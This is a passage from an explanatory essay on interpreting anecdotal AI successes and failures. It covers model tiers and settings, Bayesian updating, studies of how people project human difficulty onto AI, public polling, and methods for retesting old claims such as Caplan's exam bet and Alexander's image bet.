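| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | 12.6 | 11 months |

Release dates give a rough check on the lags of seven and ten months calculated for the two Claude pairs. Anthropic released the stronger model in each pair about nine months after the weaker one, so the lags are reasonable.

The GPT-3.5 pair shows why a model's age can be a poor guide to its ability. In 2023 free ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, while subscribers could use GPT-4. The version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the table dates from June 2023, three months after GPT-4, so the weaker model was the newer one. The frontier was also advancing more slowly then, by about 16 points in the 21 months after GPT-4. At that pace, the gap between the two models equalled about 16 months of progress instead of 11. For an old test, it is better to use the rate of progress from around the time the test was run.

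A tier gap adds to the age of a judgement. Suppose a colleague tried a small model a year ago, when it was 7 points behind the frontier. The frontier has gained about 14 points since, so her evidence is now 21 points, or 18 months, behind. If time horizons double every four months, the correction rises from a factor of eight for the year alone to about 23. That factor is rougher than the 18-month lag, since two models with the same index score can differ at long tasks. The year should count from the day she tried the model, not its release, because the 7-point gap already includes any time between the two.

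The same method works for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. Someone who reports running "Llama" or "Qwen" at home needs to give the exact version and size, because each name covers models from different years and of different sizes, some small enough for a laptop. Anyone can then look up the model's score and calculate its lag.

### How much the settings can change a result

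An index score can't correct for somebody running a model badly. Gringras and Salahshoor try to show how poor choices combine, using SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing faults in real software. They start with the 80.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged over 25 trials at its highest thinking setting, then apply nine downgrades. Each downgrade keeps only a fraction of the remaining score, leaving 9.9% at the end.

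The fractions they give for the first four steps show where most of the fall comes from. The running scores here are products of those fractions, which they rounded.

| Downgrade | Share of score kept | Change of model in the same step | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 90% | Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 | 73% |
| Tier | 88% | Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% |
| Harness | 53% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet | 34% |
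| Tools | 69% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o | 23% |
| Five further steps | 42% together | | 9.9% |

Only the first three steps rest on measured results from this benchmark. Gringras and Salahshoor interpolated the other six from the nearest comparisons they could find. Each measured step also changes the model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the settings. The step labelled "reasoning" replaces Opus 4.6 with Opus 4, which is nearly 12 ECI points weaker, so some or all of that loss could be due to the older model. The fall from 80.8% to 9.9% is therefore closer to the combined effect of using an older, smaller model and setting it up badly than to the effect of bad settings alone.

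When Epoch AI kept the same model on this benchmark and changed only the harness, scores moved by up to 15%, far less than the 47% loss in the "harness" step. But Epoch compared harnesses that people use, and a model with no harness might do much worse. Settings can also matter more on other tests, as they did for GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-2. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, METR found in 2024 that the set-up mattered much more than the version of the model on some tasks that required a model to act in repeated steps. The effect of settings varies too much from task to task for a standard correction.

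Small losses still compound. If nine separate choices each kept 95% of a model's performance, 63% would remain, and if each kept 90%, only 39% would. Gringras and Salahshoor accept that treating the losses as independent is a simplification. For example, a model with plenty of time to reason may partly make up for a poor prompt. But a user can test a model well below its best without doing anything obviously wrong.

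### Why a free model may be close behind

People who report that AI failed are now commonly told, "You only used the free version." That reply is often fair, but it can also be an excuse. Landay told CNN in February 2026 that he saw no big difference between free and paid AI, because companies keep moving advanced features into their free versions. That same week, Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it said came closer to the Opus models it reserved for subscribers.

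Developments since then support him in some respects. In August, OpenAI replaced the free default, GPT-5.5 Instant, with GPT-5.6 Luna, and The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reported 62% fewer factual errors. In February, CNN described Codex as a tool for paying customers. By November, people with free accounts could use it, with usage limits, to run Terra, a better model than the one in free chat. People without a subscription can now try the kind of tool that Karpathy thought the scoffers had never seen.

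Other experts see a wider gap. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, compared free AI to an eager but inexperienced intern and paid AI to a seasoned one. He told Eadicicco that free AI could give surprisingly good advice, but that he wouldn't want it as a paralegal. Claude Sonnet 5, which free users got by default, is well behind Opus 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Google widened the gap further by limiting free users to Flash-Lite.

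Landay and Etzioni may both be right, because the size of the gap depends on the task. The free model may summarise a letter well enough that a better one would add little. The stronger model and its tools are more likely to matter for drafting a contract or analysing a large set of accounts. At today's pace, even a gap as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 amounts to less than a year of progress. If a free model fails badly at a task, the flagship may well succeed, but there is little reason to assume that it will.

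Successes are easier to interpret than failures. If a small free model does a task reliably, the same company's flagship very probably can too, so the exact tier matters less. But free users can't assume their model will do a task just because a model on an expensive plan did.

### Questions to ask about a reported success or failure

People seldom volunteer these details, but most can answer a few direct questions:

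- Which product did you use, and which part of it? Ordinary chat, voice and a coding tool from the same company may run on different models.
- Were you paying, and on which plan?
- What did the model menu show? If the person never opened it, assume the default for that plan.
- Did you select a thinking level or press a button such as Think? Writing "think carefully" in the message doesn't count.
- Did a notice about a limit appear? If so, a weaker model may have finished the work.
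- Could the system search the web, open the files or run code, and did it do so?
- What exactly did you ask for, and can you send the conversation?
- When was this? The month is usually enough.

Readers should ask the same questions about reported successes. When the investor Matt Shumer claimed in February 2026 that AI had built and tested an app for him, some experts doubted the claim, partly because he was vague about which model he had used and what kind of app it was.

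A partial answer is often enough to identify the system. If a friend remembers only that she used free ChatGPT and roughly when, these dates narrow it down:

| When she used free ChatGPT | Model that answered by default |
|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant |
| Just before the August 2026 change | GPT-5.5 Instant |
| Late August and September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| From mid-October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI's pages conflict) |

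If someone can't remember the month they tried an AI system or the product they used, nobody can tell which model it was. It is then quicker to ask what they typed and try the same prompt on a current model.

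## Deciding how much a first impression shows

You can know which system someone tried without knowing how much they learned from trying it. A friend might report that the flagship model on her paid plan gave her the wrong date for a bank holiday last week. The model is current and she set it up well, but her evidence is one wrong answer. How much weight it deserves depends on how often good and poor systems would each make that mistake.

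### What one failure should change

Suppose an accountant is trying a new AI system. It is either strong, meaning that it would pass 90% of the tasks she has in mind, or weak, meaning that it would pass 50%. She thinks the two are equally likely. She gives it one task and it fails. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that the system is strong:

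(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17

One failure has lowered the chance that the system is strong from 50% to 17%, because a weak system fails five times as often as a strong one. Her experience is evidence, and her doubts are reasonable. But there is still about a one in six chance that the system is strong, so it would be rash to reject it for good.

She then tries ten more tasks, and the system passes nine. A strong system would pass exactly nine about 39% of the time, and a weak one about 1% of the time, so the chance that the system is strong rises from 17% to 89%.

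The same calculation is easier to do in odds. Each failure divides the odds that the system is strong by five, and each pass multiplies them by 1.8, so it takes about three passes to make up for one failure. Giving failures more weight than passes can therefore be correct rather than a bias. Here, even the weak system passes half the tasks, so a pass is only weak evidence that the system is strong.

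All this assumes that strong systems rarely fail the task she happened to choose. The table shows the effect of one failure when they fail it more often.

| How often strong systems fail the task | How often weak systems fail it | Chance of "strong" after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 30% | 50% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If strong and weak AI systems fail a task equally often, seeing a system fail it doesn't help someone tell which kind they are using. Reading analogue clocks was probably close to such a task in March 2026, when the best model Stanford HAI charted answered only about half of ClockBench's questions correctly. A model that misread a clock that month could still have been excellent at drafting contracts.

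The accountant's initial confidence also matters. If the accountant had good reason, such as high scores on similar work, to be 95% sure that the system was strong, one failure would lower that confidence only to 79%.

The ten further tasks also have to be different from each other, because ten rewordings of one question may amount to a single piece of evidence. Ten tasks are also too few to distinguish between similar pass rates. Nine passes out of ten are strong evidence that a system's pass rate is 90% rather than 50%. But if the choice is between 90% and 80%, and both seemed equally likely beforehand, nine passes raise the probability of 90% only to 59%.

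### What people infer from one answer

Few people do this arithmetic when they try a chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge an AI as they would judge a person, by how hard the task would be for a human. They call this human projection. It is a sensible way to judge people, since an adult who gets 7 + 5 wrong will probably fail at algebra, and one who solves a hard algebra problem can presumably add. It works for an AI only if the AI tends to fail at the same things people do.

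Dreyfuss and Raux checked this with 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from TIMSS, an international school test. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong, then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. But it got about a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of difficulty, and difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results.

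In December 2023 they showed similar problems to people recruited online. One group of 911 estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each problem, and a separate group of 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Accurate estimates earned a small bonus. Participants then gave an estimate for one very hard problem, saw whether ChatGPT (or the person) had solved a different problem, and estimated again. That second problem was among either the easiest or the hardest.

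| Measure | Judging ChatGPT | Judging a person |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of success | 80% | 64% |
| Fall in the estimate for each 10 points of difficulty | 3.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Extra rise after a success, for each 10 points harder the solved problem was | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Reduction in the fall after a failure, for each 10 points harder the failed problem was | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |

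People predicted ChatGPT's average success rate almost exactly, but they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. They gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, when its real success rate was close to 80% on both.

Seeing one result moved participants' expectations in the way Dreyfuss and Raux had predicted, though not by much. Multiplying the paper's estimates by the gap between the easy and hard problems gives the size of the effect. A success on a hard problem raised expectations about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9 points. Impressive successes therefore distorted expectations more than silly mistakes did in this experiment, although people often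 say that one silly mistake is enough to put users off AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection an error. Most users know very little about how an AI works or what its developer trained it on, so it may be reasonable for them to start from what they know about people. A user who ignored how hard tasks are for people would have to learn how well the AI does on each task separately, which takes longer.

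But practice doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. In a later experiment, participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to either an AI or a person and saw whether each choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the high-school problems. Yet 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything when the researchers named it Morgan and gave it a human-like presentation, compared with 15% when they presented the same AI as a "black box".

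These groups had only 59 and 58 people. The share who found the best policy rose from 55% to 73% with the black box, but this improvement hadn't appeared in an earlier, larger sample. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that earlier sample had misjudged which problems were harder for humans, so they labelled the problems by school level in the second sample. The fall in blanket use of the AI appeared in both samples, so it is the more reliable result.

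### Whether human difficulty is still a poor guide

ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, and Dreyfuss and Raux accept that its results don't describe the best models. They argue that the mismatch between human and AI difficulty persists, but the studies they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024. Their own test also gave the model one attempt at each problem, with no tools. A direct check would need a current model and harder problems with known human error rates. A model that solved nearly all 414 problems in their test would also show no link with human difficulty, but only because it made too few mistakes to form a pattern.

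Measurements of newer models suggest that, within one kind of work, a task's difficulty for people is a fairly good guide to its difficulty for models. On METR's tasks and in OpenAI's own research, models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Time and difficulty are related, though a long task may be merely tedious.

How hard a task is for people remains a poor guide to how well a model will do it when comparing different kinds of work. Models that could complete programming tasks that take experts hours still misread clocks that people find easy, and could manage only much shorter tasks when they had to use a computer by looking at the screen.

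A reader can therefore project from one result to others, with some care. If a current model fails at a ten-minute programming task, it is reasonable to expect trouble with a ten-hour one, but misreading a clock is very weak evidence about how well it programs. The 2023 finding of no link probably overstates the problem for someone who stays within one field, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a fact about AI in general.

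### Useless answers that look strange

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection outside mathematics, with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches a parent's question to prepared answers that people have checked. When it goes wrong, it usually gives sound advice on a different question. For instance, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on brands of baby food. Neither answer is any use to her, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

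In the summer of 2024, the researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were not. The last two exchanges came from pairs in which users had asked the same thing in different words and other parents had rated both answers equally unhelpful. Half the participants saw the misunderstanding from each pair that a reasonable person might have made, and the other half saw the stranger one.

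| Outcome | Reasonable mistakes | Strange mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Strange mistakes also lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. The strangeness was weak evidence of Dewey's accuracy, because Dewey measures similarity between texts differently from a human reader, and most of its answers were good. The evidence on later use is weak because the percentages represent roughly 15 people versus six. The evidence for a difference in which link people chose is much stronger. All the useless exchanges came from five pairs, so another set of mistakes might have had a larger or smaller effect.

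People who repeat a story about an AI mistake have probably chosen it because the mistake is absurd. The absurdity makes the story memorable, but the experiment suggests that it also leads listeners to treat the mistake as stronger evidence than an ordinary one that did just as much harm. It is more useful for a user to know how often such mistakes happen and whether they are easy to catch.

### Losing trust after a visible error

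Statistical algorithms often make more accurate forecasts than people do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it perform, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Participants had to choose whether their bonus would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or a human's, and many who had seen the algorithm beat the human still chose the human.

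This can cost organisations money. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, describes a survey of 240 firms by Sanders and Manrodt. Many of the firms didn't use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors. A survey can't show that the algorithms caused the difference, because firms that use them may be better run in other ways.

Later work suggests that people don't simply distrust machines. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019, *Algorithm appreciation*) found that people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings can both be right, since people may start with high expectations of a machine and lower them sharply when they see it fail. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection is part of the explanation, because it can make people too confident or not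 confident enough, depending on which successes and failures they have seen.

Losing trust after an error can still be rational, and the accountant was right to lower their confidence from 50% to 17%. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose more trust in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after the same mistake, which is hard to defend. Someone comparing an AI with a colleague should give both the same tasks and count the mistakes each makes.

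### Carrying a result over to a different task

People usually extend their first impression of an AI system beyond the question that produced it. Someone who sees a chatbot explain a mortgage well may then trust it with a tax return. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such reasoning for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

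For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. They seem to sense which subjects are related. For example, an answer about a television comedy didn't alter their expectations about arithmetic. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that were more likely to change beliefs, then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise an estimate.

According to its predictions, the chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The exact percentages may partly reflect the choice of pairs, but the survey answers also showed more revisions after wrong answers. Easy questions show why this happens. A correct answer to a basic question about colours did little to raise expectations about advanced chemistry, while a wrong one was more likely to lower them, which would be good reasoning if the answers came from a human expert.

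Vafa and colleagues use an imaginary case to show how a better model can lead to worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. The second model does at least as well on every question. Yet users who see it solve multivariable problems will trust it with all calculus, and will get wrong answers to questions that users of the first model would never have asked.

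They then tested whether this happens with real models by comparing eight models' answers with the beliefs people would form after seeing one earlier answer. If users relied on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched their expectations best. It scored 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.466. If users required 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392.

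The ranking at 99% is weak evidence because all eight scores lie within 0.013 of each other, come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and are based on a model's predictions of human beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves. It seems clear, though, that GPT-4's large advantage disappeared when mistakes mattered more. One instructive failure came from Llama 2, an open-weight model, which correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football team but then failed on an almost identical problem about the same team.

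These models date from 2023 and earlier, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's reasoning to change as they gain experience with AI. Whatever the exact scores, a good answer on a related task isn't enough when a mistake would be serious, and the user should test the model on the task itself.

### Expecting too much before the first try

People can also misjudge an AI before they have seen it do anything. In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of an AI system or another person. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the people they were compared with.

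Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and other people to beat them by only 0.8. Those who learned the true scores after every set adjusted most within the first four to six sets. But after all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people. For the less accurate systems, the remaining difference was about 0.2.

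To find out whether people credit an AI with one general ability or several, Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Participants noticed that an AI could be better at some topics than others. But they expected its scores on art history, video games, cities and mathematics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the real variation was about the same for both.

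The study covers one kind of task and took place weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so its estimate of how far people overrate AI may be out of date. But its finding about general ability fits the other experiments well. Someone who assumes that an AI has a single level of intelligence will conclude too much from both its successes and its failures. A user who discovers that a chatbot writes excellent letters can overestimate its other abilities, and one who discovers that it can't count the letters in a word can underestimate them.

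### When a better model arrives

New evidence can correct a bad first impression only if people keep collecting it. Dreyfuss and Raux illustrate this with a mathematical model of a firm that decides whether to use AI for an easy task, a hard task, both or neither. They look for stable decisions, in which the firm does what seems best given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything it has observed. Using no AI is always stable, however good the AI is, because a firm that never uses it never sees evidence against its low opinion.

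Their model also implies that if the firm fully projects human difficulty onto AI, using it for only one of the two tasks is never stable. After good results on one task, the firm concludes that the AI is better than its staff at everything, and after poor results it gives up on AI altogether. When the technology improves over time, such a firm adopts AI too late and then uses it for too much. This is theory, and real managers are seldom so consistent, but the first result needs very few assumptions, because somebody who stopped using AI in 2023 has had no later experience with it that could change their mind.

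People who do try each new model still have to choose what to compare it with. Many users and commentators were disappointed when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and some took it as a sign that progress was slowing. GPT-5 is a good test of such impressions because METR and Epoch AI have measured it and its predecessors.

GPT-5 was a modest step up from o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. Its 50% time horizon was about 1.8 times as long, close to what would be expected if time horizons doubled every four months. But the two models' uncertainty intervals overlap, so it is unsurprising that users with a handful of prompts saw little difference.

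GPT-5's time horizon was about 60 times as long as that of GPT-4, released 29 months earlier. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4, nearly twice the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Anyone who expected GPT-5 to match that earlier jump got more than that in total, but OpenAI had already delivered much of the gain in models with other names, such as o1 and o3.

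The disappointment was therefore a fair reaction to a single launch, especially from people who already used o3, but it was poor evidence of a slowdown. The index slightly supports the pessimists, because it rose about 8 points in the eight months from o1 to GPT-5, a rate of 12 a year, which is slightly below Epoch's estimate of 14 to 15. But six months after GPT-5's launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had more than three times its time horizon. The size of the jump in a version number has no fixed relation to the size of the jump in ability. Comparing models released a year or more apart is a better way to judge whether progress is slowing.

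### What polls show about the public

Many people form their views of AI from a few tries, so it would be useful to know how accurate those views are. Pollsters often ask about AI, but most of their questions are about approval, feelings or expected effects. The table gives some typical questions. The 2024 and 2025 results come from surveys by the polling company Ipsos and the Pew Research Center, as reported by Stanford HAI. The 2026 result comes from Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026).

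| Poll | Question | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2025, 30 countries | Do AI products have more benefits than drawbacks? | 59% agree | Approval |
| Ipsos, 2025, 30 countries | Do AI products make you nervous? | 52% agree | Feelings |
| Pew, 2024, US adults | Will AI have a positive effect on medical care over 20 years? | 44% say yes | Expected effects |
| Pew, 2025, US adults | How much have you heard about AI? | 47% say "a lot" | Awareness |
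| Ipsos, 2026, 32 countries | Has AI saved you time at work in the past year? | 62% of workers say yes | Reported experience |

None of these questions tests whether people know what current systems can do. The time-saving question comes closest, but a worker can save time with a weak model without knowing what a strong one could do. More than half of the people Ipsos surveyed also said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but nobody checked whether they did.

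People can disapprove of AI without underestimating it. In the Pew surveys from 2024, 73% of AI experts but only 23% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. This gap is probably not because the public thinks AI is less capable, since 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, against 39% of the experts. People who thought AI would remain of little practical use would have little reason to expect job losses.

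Experts can be gloomy about AI too, and for reasons other than thinking it is weak. Only 11% of them expected it to have a positive effect on elections, close to the public's 9%. An AI that writes persuasive lies would be very capable and also bad for elections. The public does tend to forecast slower progress than experts do, but forecasting what AI will do in 2030 is different from knowing what it can do today.

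The same caution applies to changes in opinion over time. In 2026 Ipsos reported that attitudes had moved little since a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the launch of ChatGPT, and that opinions were changing more slowly than the technology. The best models improved enormously over those years. Many people may not have noticed, as you'd expect if they judged AI by early tries or free versions. But they could also have noticed and felt much the same, or become both more excited and more nervous. Ipsos found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common in 2026, often in the same people.

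To test what the public knows, a poll would need questions whose answers can be checked. It could ask, for example, how many of 100 pictures of clocks the best available model would read correctly, or what length of programming task the model could complete half the time. It would also have to ask which AI products people had used and when, because an answer that was wrong in 2026 might have been right for the model the person tried in 2024.

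## Retesting an old claim that AI cannot do something

Many claims that AI can't do something began with one published failure. If the original question survives, anyone with access to a current model can try it again, often within minutes. A single success is weak evidence, though, just as the single failure was.

### How to run a retest

1. Find the original prompt, the model and its settings, the date, and the answer that people counted as a failure.
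2. Run the prompt unchanged on a current frontier model, in a new chat.
3. Write several new versions that need the same ability but change the names, numbers and setting. Decide what counts as a correct answer before running them.
4. Repeat every version, starting a new chat each time.
5. Report how often the model succeeded, with separate rates for the original prompt and the new versions.

Running the original prompt unchanged allows a fair comparison with the old result. New versions are also needed because once a failure is famous, the prompt and its correct answer can end up in training data, and a developer can fix that one example without improving the underlying ability. Suppose a model passes the original prompt in all 20 runs but passes the new versions in only 12 of 20. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so either the new versions are harder or the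 original is no longer a useful test.

### How many runs to do

If a model fails a fraction f of the time, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − f)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave plausible, which statisticians call a one-sided 95% bound:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | The true failure rate could still be as high as |
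|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Twenty clean runs are more than enough to contradict "AI cannot do this", but too few to trust the model with work in which one error in ten would matter. The formula also applies to failures, so a model that fails four runs out of four could still have a success rate of up to 53%.

All this assumes that the runs are independent. A repeat in the same chat isn't, because the model can see its earlier answer. Twenty runs of one prompt show only how the model handles that prompt. Running five versions of the prompt four times each gives better evidence about the ability, and asking 20 different questions gives better evidence still.

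### Sorting the result

| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Gone | The model passes the original and the new versions, in enough runs to rule out a failure rate that would matter |
| Rarer | The model succeeds clearly more often than the old one did, but still fails |
| Unchanged | The old and new rates differ by no more than chance would explain, in a test large enough to detect a useful improvement |
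| Untested | Nobody has the original prompt, or the retest used only the original wording, or a chatbot can't attempt the task at all |

Clock reading belongs under "rarer", because the top ClockBench score rose sharply between 2025 and March 2026 but stayed well below the human score.

### Caplan's economics exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT the autumn 2022 midterm from his labour economics course. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, according to his original write-up, quoted in Matthew Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan had expected a better score than that, though not a good one, and he doubted that amazing results were coming soon because he thought at least 95% of new technologies fell far short of what was promised.

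Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI, disagreed, and he and Caplan made a $500 bet. *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) sets out the terms. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Barnett wins if it earns an A on at least five.

Three months later, after OpenAI had released GPT-4, a reader named Collin Gray gave it the same exam. Caplan graded its answers 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class (*GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, 2023). He had expected AI to get a C that year and a B in three years. He suspected that GPT-4's training data included his blog post, which contained the answers, though knowledgeable friends told him it did not.

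Caplan then tried a fresh exam, as a retester should. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, published on 3 April 2023, covers a midterm for a new course, which had no earlier exams for a model to have seen. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. Each exam was a single run, and Caplan knew he was marking an AI's answers, but the improvement was too large for either weakness to explain easily.

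The claim "AI gets a D on this exam" was no longer true of GPT-4, but the model still got basic economics wrong, though less often. On the labour economics midterm, it got 3 out of 10 for a question about licensing car mechanics, which Caplan thought needed only basic supply and demand.

Caplan accepted the result, writing that "Base rates have clearly failed me", but he didn't concede the bet. He put his chance of winning by luck at 10 to 15%. That was reasonable, because even a model that earned an A on 90% of his exams would get fewer than five As on six exams about 11% of the time.

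### Alexander's five pictures

In June 2022 the best image generators could draw a fox, an astronaut and some lipstick, but they might put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt asked for it on the fox. They lacked compositionality, the ability to build a whole from its parts in the right relations. The blogger Scott Alexander expected such problems to disappear after a few months of research. A reader called Vitor thought solving them properly was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

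*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) describes a $100 bet on five image prompts. One was for an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. A model passed a prompt if at least one of ten images was correct in every detail, and Alexander would win if the best model passed three prompts by June 2025.

Alexander declared victory after three months, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). Many readers disagreed, so Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a data-labelling company, asked his professional labellers to judge the images. They accepted the images for only one of the five prompts. Alexander withdrew the claim and waited.

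| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander |

Gwern, the judge both men had agreed on, confirmed the win in 2025. The failure had lasted between two and a half and three years, so Vitor was too pessimistic and Alexander's "few months" was far too optimistic. Forecasters on Metaculus were also too optimistic. Their community forecast for *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) gave a 90% chance of a win in 2023.

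Marking the images was a problem throughout. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits Imagen 3 with four prompts, but Alexander allowed only three. The best-of-ten rule was also generous. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have about a 77% chance of passing three or more prompts. It is more informative to report how many images satisfied each prompt, as Chen did for the cat prompt (nine out of ten) in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*.

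Vitor conceded, but he complained that Alexander had changed the terms slightly and announced results without consulting him. Alexander (2025) apologised in *Open Thread 390*.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025), a long-standing critic of this kind of AI, agreed that Alexander had won but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. He tried new prompts, asking it for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed all four times. He argued that success on the old prompts proves little, because people have discussed them in public for three years and developers can train a model on them.

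Training on the famous prompts can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also drew new scenes of similar difficulty. Marcus himself reports that it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. It failed on harder scenes, including one Alexander made up with a fox, a raven, a key and a newspaper. By mid-2025 the claim that AI couldn't draw scenes like those in the bet was no longer true, but failures of compositionality in general had only become rarer.

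Image models have improved since then. In April 2026 Willison posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a pelican riding a bicycle, an astronaut riding the pelican and a horse riding the astronaut. But this is one picture, and people tend to share the ones that work. Running Marcus's stage prompt 20 times on a current model, with some new casts of characters, would be a better check.

### Claims that are harder to retest

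In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a model trained only on text would not learn that when somebody pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He was making a prediction, not reporting a failed answer, so there is no original prompt or model to recover and no date from which to measure how long the failure lasted.

A correct answer from a current chatbot about what happens to the object would show only that the example no longer works. It wouldn't establish whether text alone is enough, because developers train many current models on pictures as well as text, and the example has been public since 2022.

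LeCun was still making the wider argument in March 2024. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he asks why AI systems can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or learn in one go to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, as a ten-year-old can. Checking this would require a car or a robot rather than a chatbot, and the test would have to measure how much practice the system needed as well as whether it succeeded.

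The car-wash question, by contrast, is almost too easy to try. In 2026 people passed round a question from somebody who wants to wash their car at a nearby car wash and asks whether to walk or drive. Some chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there too, and people shared these answers as proof that AI lacks common sense. A screenshot of one answer doesn't show how often the model fails, and it often leaves out the model's name and effort setting. No single person made the claim, so nobody can retract it.

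Some variants of this question should have walking as the right answer. For example, a person who only wants to buy a gift voucher at the car wash can leave the car at home. A model that had only learned to answer "drive" whenever a car wash came up would pass the original every time and fail the voucher version. The claim remains untested for a model until someone has run both kinds of question on it repeatedly.

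### The same exam, several models

Medical licensing exams allow more controlled retests, since researchers can give successive models the same hundreds of questions and mark the answers against an official key. *Advancing medical AI* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,188 questions from six sittings of Taiwan's exam for medical students. *Evaluating the performance of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and GPT-4o* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 600 questions from each of two years of China's national exam.

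| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2021 to 2024 | 65.7% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| China, 2020 | 50.5% | 74.7% | 84.2% |
| China, 2021 | 50.8% | 72.3% | 88.2% |

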